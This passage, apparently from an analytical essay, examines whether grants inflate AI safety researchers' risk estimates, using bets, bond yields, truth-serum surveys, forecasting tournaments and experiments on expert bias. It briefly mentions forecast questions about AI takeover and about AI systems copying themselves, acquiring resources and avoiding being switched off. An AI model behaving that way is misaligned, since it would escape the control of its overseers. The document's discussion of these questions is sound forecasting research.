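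Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has a longer bet with Caplan. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has transformed the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky hadn't decided whether the changes would be dramatically good or bad. Caplan judges whether a given year qualifies, so Karnofsky must trust him to rule against his own interest.

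Safety researchers have several honest reasons to decline such offers. The proposed event may not match what they expect, the deadline may be too early, or the money may be tied up for decades. They may also not want to spend time settling the terms. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and a reader asked him and a colleague whether any bet against short timelines would benefit both sides. Shlegeris had just said he didn't want to spend time working out the detailed definitions in a forecasting question about the same subject, so he probably wouldn't want to negotiate a contract over a few hundred dollars either.

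### Should worried people stop saving?

Caplan also says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their view seriously. This is only his impression of the people he has met, and the strength of his point depends heavily on how high their risk estimates are.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years, spread evenly over the period. That is a risk of about 1.1% a year. She should treat her pension as if it earned 1.1 percentage points less, which might lead her to save a little less but not to run up credit card debt. She still thinks there is an 80% chance that AI won't kill everyone in that time, in which case she will need the pension.

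An 80% chance of extinction within ten years is a risk of about 15% a year. Ordinary retirement saving is very hard to justify for someone who expects this, though they may still want money to spend on preventing the disaster. Pension contributions would therefore be a useful test only for people with very high, near-term estimates, and a researcher would have to count their donations as well as personal spending such as holidays.

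Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* describes a common reply from people who worry about AI when they are challenged to back their views with money, which is that they bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and got rich. Buying those shares only shows that they expected AI to be profitable, as did plenty of investors who never worried about extinction.

### What doom should do to interest rates

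Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if many people expect either doom or very rapid growth. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save, and those who expect to become rich have less reason to. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher rates.

A standard formula in economics expresses this as:

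*real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth*

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If it is 1, an economy that everyone expects to grow at 30% a year, which is the rate Chow and his colleagues use for transformative AI, would have real interest rates above 30%. Extinction risk adds to the rate one for one:

| What lenders believe, with the risk spread evenly | Addition to real interest rates |
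|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 25% chance by 2100 | 0.4 points |
| 50% chance within ten years | 7 points |
| 80% chance within ten years | 16 points |

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over those decades or markets were badly wrong.

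But the argument from low interest rates is much stronger against some estimates than others. Low rates show that lenders don't think extinction is likely within ten years. They show almost nothing about whether lenders would accept the safety leaders' estimate of 25% by 2100, because that risk would add only 0.4 percentage points to rates, too little to detect among the other things that move them. Even if all of that risk fell within the next twenty years, it would add only about 1.4 points.

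### Replies, and what happened by 2026

One objection is that nobody has a good reason to correct the market. An investor who bets on extinction won't live to collect, and one who bets on explosive growth will collect when she hardly needs the money. Either investor might sensibly spend more, but one person's spending won't move the world's interest rates. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. The objection is persuasive about extinction itself, but an investor who expects other people to become alarmed can profit earlier by betting now that rates will rise and selling when they do.

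Another objection is that interest rates might not rise. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI replaces most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his advice to be cautious about reading market expectations from long-term bonds. His result depends on people differing from one another. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains that good news about AI could make the owners of risky assets richer while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less.

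Andrews and Farboodi also measured yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

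In the simplest model, this means that each release made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The average release would have cut the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. If that were right and the effects lasted, 30 releases would have cut it by nearly 3 points, so investors would have had to start out expecting at least a 3% chance every year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including that AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

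By 2026 real rates had risen. The 30-year rate averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). On 31 March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said it was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He saw no strong sign that markets expected growth of 30%, though he thought growth of 5% would be hard to detect. By 23 November the rate was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026).

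If fear of extinction had caused the whole rise of 0.6 points, lenders would have added about 17 percentage points to their estimate of the risk over thirty years. There are more ordinary explanations, none of which involves fear of extinction. CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025, and that governments were borrowing heavily too. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise mostly to inflation from the war in Iran. In Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026), a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggests that investors might expect an AI productivity boom.

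Bond prices are still an attractive check on the safety field because most bond investors have no safety grants and no reputation for worrying about AI. They also lose money if they misjudge the future. If real rates jumped to 10% with little new borrowing and no sign of faster growth, that would be strong evidence that people outside the field shared its fears. Moderate rates wouldn't be strong evidence that outsiders had rejected those fears, because investors may have studied the arguments and rejected them or may never have thought about extinction. In either case, the rates wouldn't show why safety researchers think differently.

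### Paying people for honest answers

A survey can reward honest answers even when nobody will ever know the truth. One method is reciprocal scoring. The organisers recruit two groups of good forecasters and pay each person according to how close her estimate is to the other group's median, which she can't see. If she expects the others to be careful and well informed, her best strategy is to work out what the evidence supports, because they will be doing the same. In a 2021 paper, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues reported that, on questions with known answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against actual outcomes.

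When reciprocal scoring is used for AI risk, the answers depend heavily on which group the forecaster has to match. A safety researcher who has to match other safety researchers will give the field's usual number, whether or not she believes it. If she has to match superforecasters, she may give a low number that she thinks is wrong. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better for learning what a careful outsider would conclude than for learning what a researcher privately believes.

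The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to elicit private opinions. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

The trick relies on the fact that people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Suppose the question is whether the risk from AI is above 10%. People who privately think it is expect 40% of respondents to agree with them, while people who think it isn't expect only 20% to say yes. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share (a geometric average). If each person is right about the share, the scores she can expect are:

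| Private opinion | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is above 10% | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Risk is 10% or less | −0.14 | +0.06 |

People do best by telling the truth, whether they hold the majority or the minority opinion. Someone in the minority doesn't have to pretend to agree with the majority, because her answer only has to be more common than other people predicted.

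The best evidence that this works comes from another group with something to hide. In 2012 Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein published a survey of over 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how honest their answers were, as measured by the truth serum. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody could check the answers, but few people would falsely confess to fraud, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

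The psychologists were told that the formula rewarded honesty but didn't see it, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the mathematics. Safety researchers, many of whom know some game theory, might look the formula up and coordinate their answers. The payment is also tiny compared with a grant of $257,000, so a researcher who was exaggerating for her donor would give up the bonus unless the survey were also anonymous.

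## Have the people with higher estimates been worse forecasters?

Bets and anonymous answers can't reveal a sincere bias. Detecting one requires comparing people's beliefs with what turns out to be true. Nobody can do this for extinction, but people who worry about AI also forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and dangerous capabilities, and anyone can check those forecasts within a few years.

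If money or status pushes a researcher toward higher risk estimates, it probably also pushes her toward predicting faster progress, because faster progress makes the danger look closer. Suppose her evidence supports a 25% chance that AI will reach some milestone by next year. An incentive term of 1.56 in log-odds, which would raise a 5% estimate to 20%, would raise that 25% to 61%. Over many such questions, she would predict far more progress than occurred.

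But someone who forecasts AI progress accurately can still be wrong about catastrophe. In 1945, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that countries would build thousands of nuclear weapons, but wrongly predicted a nuclear war by 1960. Bias may also be worst on questions that nobody will ever score.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had earned their reputations mainly on short-range political and economic questions. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the recruitment notice, offered participants $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement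 and accuracy. It also quotes a statement that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, so critics can't attribute the results to its grants.

Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts then worked in separate groups, and later each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts to argue and forecast again. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, and they also gave prizes for good explanations.

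The median AI expert was much more worried than the median superforecaster:

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The post that set off the 2023 argument about these forecasters gave the experts' last figure as 3.9%, but the institute's table gives 3%. The gap between 3% and 0.38% is 2.1 in log-odds, larger than the effect critics attribute to incentives.

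Months of discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. When the institute called back a few forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, they mostly kept their estimates.

The discussion may not have been very good, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He thought that 59 questions spread everyone's attention too thinly. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was changing the mind of someone who found it mysterious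 how an AI could understand causality, by pointing him to Judea Pearl's work. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Which group saw the progress coming?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's forecasts had known outcomes, out of a total that the institute now counts as 172 (presumably because many of the 59 questions covered several dates). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

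| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

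Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the less worried group underestimated it more. If worry about AI came with a large general bias towards expecting progress, we would expect the experts, who were more worried, to have overestimated it.

A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 on the Olympiad result alone, because the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the other group did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but the results aren't independent, so the right figure is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65.

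The experts may also have done better on AI because they expect a lot from technology in general, and those expectations happened to be right for AI. They expected more than superforecasters did from green technology too, and there they were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million and 0.32 million. But the climate errors don't fit a simple account in which experts exaggerate risks for money either, because an expert who needed the problem to look hopeless would have underestimated the solutions.

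### Were the more accurate forecasters less worried?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero. People who gave high estimates of AI risk were about as accurate at short-term forecasting as people who gave low ones.

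This counts against a crude version of the critics' view, in which worried people are simply bad at judging evidence, but it is weak evidence about anything subtler. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did worse than a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change. Being good at predicting that hydrogen prices will barely move may not help much in forecasting the effects of a technology that could transform society or kill everyone.

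A few people who are worried about AI have excellent forecasting records. A reader commenting on the tournament's announcement pointed out that three of the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for repeated success (the team Samotsvety, the website Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford) gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample drawn from Alexander's own circle. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, according to the biographies published with *AI 2027*. But these examples were chosen because they are both worried and successful, so we can't infer from them how accurate worried people are on average.

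The best evidence for the critics is in the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Karger and his colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. They think this fits people who look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when there is less danger of an embarrassing score.

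The result also fits people who have honestly concluded that AI will become dangerous later. Someone who expects trouble only when AI far surpasses humans has no reason to give strange forecasts for 2024. People with nothing to sell also overestimate how many others share their opinion. The result is about as likely under either explanation, so it should change a neutral reader's view very little.

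Sceptics of AI risk like to cite the tournament's finding that people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the fifth of AI experts who predicted best, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them presumably knew, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who makes this mistake and puts extinction at 30% will miss both groups' medians by a lot, while someone who makes it at 0.4% will still be close to one of them.

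### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The 22-person project in which neither side moved much was an "adversarial collaboration" that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried side had eleven experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

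By the end, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log-odds, these were shifts of 0.29 and 0.18, which together closed about 8% of the original gap. Participants didn't credit all of this to each other's arguments. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

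These estimates cover only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One AI researcher commented that this definition included perhaps a quarter of the takeovers he expected, since AI systems that seized control might let people live and the economy grow. The institute had checked a broader outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the groups' estimates were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

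One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. If it didn't, the worried group would be somewhat reassured. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow a 22.7-point gap by 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%.

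That figure understates how willing the sceptics were to change their minds. A rise from 0.1% to 1% multiplies their estimate by ten. If the worried group's estimate stays the same, that rise closes less than a twenty-fifth of the original gap in percentage points, but 40% of it in log-odds. The sceptics didn't expect to see the evidence that would move them this far.

Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The worried group cared about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and about whether major powers would go to war, which could accelerate investment in AI. Sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems harmfully seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities were poor cruxes for both groups, yet they make up most of the questions scored so far.

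The two sides even agreed about how capable AI would become. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform human minds in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when the institute asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So even a perfect record on the first question would be very weak evidence of who is right on the second.

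### Why hours of argument changed so little

If estimates simply followed evidence, sensible people who shared their evidence should end up closer together. Karger and colleagues say that the tournament's deadlock would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence. But people can share every argument and still disagree about which kinds of argument to trust. The worried group gave weight to chains of theoretical reasoning, while the sceptics doubted that such chains help predict the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

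If incentives explained the deadlock, the worried side should have been harder to move. A superforecaster who commented on the project made this case, writing that if AI safety people are right, they are some of the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%. But the worried side's median estimate moved more than the sceptics', and it moved down. This is slight evidence, because there were only eleven people on each side. The organisers had also chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, so their failure to move doesn't show how a random group of clever outsiders would have responded.

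One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. The institute thinks the more likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but it could equally be a wish to fit in. If so, both groups share that wish, and it has nothing to do with grants.

### Scores for people who expected the most

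Hardly anyone in the tournament was as worried about AI as the people critics complain about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers at AI Digest, covers a group with that level of worry. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mostly through X and a newsletter, forecast what AI would do by the end of the year. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction, and half expected human-level AI by 2030.

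| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
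| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As a group, respondents were nearly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. If they strongly wished for rapid progress, it did little harm to their forecasts. Some of the starting points were out of date by the time people answered, because OpenAI had announced its o3 model, so part of the predicted growth had already happened.

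The survey also had questions about danger itself. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. They gave a 60% chance to an increase in the cybersecurity rating and 65% to an increase in the rating for models acting autonomously, and both happened. So this rather alarmed group underestimated the likelihood of the clearest warning about weapons. Critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products can fairly reject OpenAI's own rating as proof, though some respondents had expected OpenAI to play the risks down.

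The predictions in *AI 2027* have been less accurate. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The group had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. It says this estimate was too high from the start because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

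They got 65% by first averaging the predictions within each category, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress was 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of their model, but 66% of the pace predicted by the curve they originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. A later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the graders, reports that revenue has since moved further ahead.

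The 65% grade was self-assigned, but the team had no obvious reason to invent it. How embarrassing it is depends on what they were claiming. Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but no longer matched it at publication. Readers who remember only the "2027" could understandably take it as the forecast. The grade dates from early 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

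Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, made in 2021 about the next five years of AI, missed in the other direction. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, reviews the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and is mostly admiring. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, although Kokotajlo had predicted 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half sooner than he had predicted. But the wave of AI-generated propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

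### What the errors do to the hypothesis

Worried people may judge AI's capabilities well and exaggerate the consequences, but two or three questions about consequences are far too few to establish this. Kokotajlo underestimated what AI would be able to do and was too pessimistic about how people would use it for propaganda. The 421 forecasters also expected far more public concern than there was, and some of those with the highest estimates thought that worries about jobs and safety would spread quickly. The weapons rating, however, is evidence against such a pattern.

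The record is good evidence against a large bias in everything worried people believe about AI. An incentive term of 1.56 applied to every forecast would have produced large overestimates almost everywhere, but the actual errors go in both directions, and some of the largest are underestimates. However, the record is almost no evidence against a bias that affects only estimates of catastrophe. A person who forecasts benchmarks carefully because she knows she will be scored might still be careless about extinction, since she knows that forecast won't be scored.

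Critics who fall back on that narrower claim can no longer prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that superforecasters have the better track record, as many of them do. If accuracy on short-term questions isn't evidence of who is right about extinction, it doesn't support the superforecasters' estimate either. The superforecasters also had the worse record of the two groups on AI progress, where a record would be most relevant.

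More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds should shift by 9 to 1 in the experts' favour, but if he doesn't, they should shift by only about 1.09 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour, because both groups thought this more likely.

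## Could existing data settle the question, and what study would?

No published dataset tracks the same people's answers to the same question about AI risk for years and records who was paying them each time. Combining existing sources could narrow the dispute but probably not end it. A new study could do better, and it could be surprisingly small if incentives inflate estimates by as much as critics say.

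### The data that exist

| Source | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' grant records | Who received money, when, and how much | Risk estimates, and usually the names of the staff whom a grant paid |
| AI Impacts surveys | Thousands of risk estimates from four rounds | Each respondent's funding, and any link between one person's answers in different rounds |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Repeated forecasts from the same people, and their type of employer | Repeated questions about catastrophe, and many people who live on safety grants |
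| Surveys of the safety field in 2020, 2021 and 2026 | Risk estimates from people who work on AI risk | The same people and the same wording each time |
| The 2022 forecasting tournament | Risk estimates, accuracy, and attendance at effective altruism meetups | Funding, and later estimates from most participants |

The institute is best placed to combine two of these. If it repeated its 2026 questions about catastrophe, it could look up its panellists' employers in the grant records and compare how estimates change in organisations that gained or lost an AI safety donor.

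Some researchers have presumably answered more than one AI Impacts survey. If AI Impacts kept a private record of who they were, it could link their answers across rounds without releasing any names. The best question to compare would be the one about "extremely bad" outcomes, because everyone answers it in every round.

A cheaper step would be to end the next survey by asking whether a donor worried about AI has paid any of the respondent's salary in the past three years. Only about a tenth of respondents in 2023 took a particular interest in the subject, so the funded group would be small, perhaps 200 people at most. That is enough for a comparison, but the comparison couldn't show whether the money or the worry came first.

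Participants could be identified even without their names, because grant records are public and some list individuals and exact amounts. If a researcher published an anonymous file with a risk estimate next to an award of $33,750, anyone could look up the recipient. An independent organisation would have to match the estimates to the grants, put the amounts into broad bands, and release averages only for groups of, say, 20 or more. Participants would also have to trust these protections. A grantee who suspects that her donor will see her answer has a reason to give the one he would like, which is the kind of bias the study is meant to measure.

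Question wording can cause errors even within one project. In 2025 the institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a probability. The two are different, because someone could be almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it was. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

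The biggest problem with combining these sources is that nobody assigned the funding at random. Researchers in law, medicine and psychology have faced the same problem, and some have solved it.

### Experts who think one side hired them

Expert witnesses, like safety researchers, can depend on people who prefer one conclusion. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether this matters by misleading experts about who had hired them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they recruited experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering a two-day workshop on tests for evaluating sexually violent predators, and the experts agreed to do some paid consulting in return.

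The team then paid 108 experts to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk tests. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group gave risk scores up to 0.85 standard deviations higher (Neal, 2016, *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*). With a gap that large, about 80% of the prosecution's experts would score an offender higher than the average defence expert would.

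To adapt this to AI, someone could hire machine-learning consultants to read the same test results for a new model and estimate the chance that it will cause serious harm. Half would work for a safety charity and half for the company that made the model. If the charity and the company commissioned the work together and assigned the consultants to the two sides at random, nobody would have to deceive anyone. Deception would be risky in such a small field because the consultants might discuss the work with each other.

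This experiment would show whether a client can sway a technical judgement within a few days. It would be much weaker evidence about the effect of a ten-year career. A lawyer also openly wants to win, whereas donors generally say they want to know the truth, so the pressure on a grantee may be weaker or just harder to notice.

Neal's survey shows why random assignment matters. She asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Those eighteen averaged 2.04 on a 1-to-9 scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.33 among the 140 who would work for anyone. So experts choose sides that suit their opinions, and Murrie's experiment shows that being assigned a side also changes their judgements. Researchers studying AI risk estimates should expect to find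 both effects.

A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse, each with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Who sent the letter made no statistically significant difference to how credible participants found the allegation. But those hired by the defence picked more evidence that favoured the defence than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. A study of AI risk should therefore ask people for both their estimate and the evidence that persuaded them.

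### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a stake in a dispute while keeping their information identical. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, taken from a real case in Texas, and each predicts how much the judge awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then bargain over a settlement, and both lose money if they fail to agree. Some pairs learn which side each person is on before they read the testimony, and others only after they make their predictions.

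Participants who knew their side first interpreted the testimony in its favour. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that the gap between the two sides' predictions was about $25,500 (0.93 standard deviations) wider in pairs who knew their side first, a large difference given that the judge had awarded only $30,560. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment, the corresponding effect was less than half as large, at 0.39 standard deviations.

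The same design would work for AI risk with students who are new to the subject. They would all read the same collection of arguments, but half would know before reading which side they would be paid to argue. But nobody could reward them for accurately predicting the risk of extinction, because there is no equivalent of the judge's award to compare with their answers. Arguing a side for an hour is also very different from building a reputation on it.

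In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) asked people who had played a prosecutor or defence counsel in a mock trial to predict the court's ruling after they had stopped playing the role. Their predictions were still biased, even though they expected a substantial reward for accuracy. Studies of people who leave AI safety could face the same problem, because if a former safety researcher still puts the risk at 20% three years after leaving, her estimate may still include a bias from her old job.

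This bias may be partly curable. Spamann (2024) notes that Babcock's team eliminated it in a later study by asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. This suggests an inexpensive test for AI risk estimates. Researchers could ask safety staff, and equally worried people without a safety job, to list the best reasons they might be wrong and then give their estimates again. Both groups' estimates might fall a little, because listing objections may make people take them more seriously. If the safety staff's estimates fell much further, that would suggest that their jobs had kept them from considering those objections.

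### Debaters who don't choose their side

Competitive debaters may be the closest match to safety researchers, because they argue skilfully, care about winning, and speak in front of people whose respect matters to them. Schwardmann and his colleagues ran experiments at four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly decide who argues for each motion. The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research. Just before they spoke, they estimated how likely it was that factual statements helpful to one side or the other were true, and how likely their side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion.

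Debaters already believed their own side more than their opponents did. The gap was about 7 percentage points for the factual statements and 6 for the other debates, or 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations. The gaps were about the same size after an hour of hearing both sides. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day, 80% of the post-debate gap remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters were about half as biased on the factual statements but just as biased about which side would win.

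These effects are much smaller than the one critics attribute to grants. If AI risk estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, raising an estimate from 5% to 20% takes a shift of 1.56, or about one standard deviation. A gap of 0.26 standard deviations is only 0.4 in log-odds. That gap is between two opposing sides, so someone who started out neutral would move about half as far, which would raise an estimate of 5% to about 6%.

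But a debater prepares for 15 minutes and may have to argue the other way in the next round, while a safety researcher can argue the same side for years. Nobody knows whether the bias keeps growing over that time or stops growing after the first week. The bias also depends heavily on the topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the bias about facts was more than three times the average, so an experiment meant to measure bias about AI risk has to use AI risk as its topic.

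Some findings of this kind also fail to replicate. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a larger version of a well-known 2015 experiment on self-serving beliefs and could not reproduce its main results. If anything, people's beliefs leaned the other way.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has by far the most data on how funders affect published research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It covers 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

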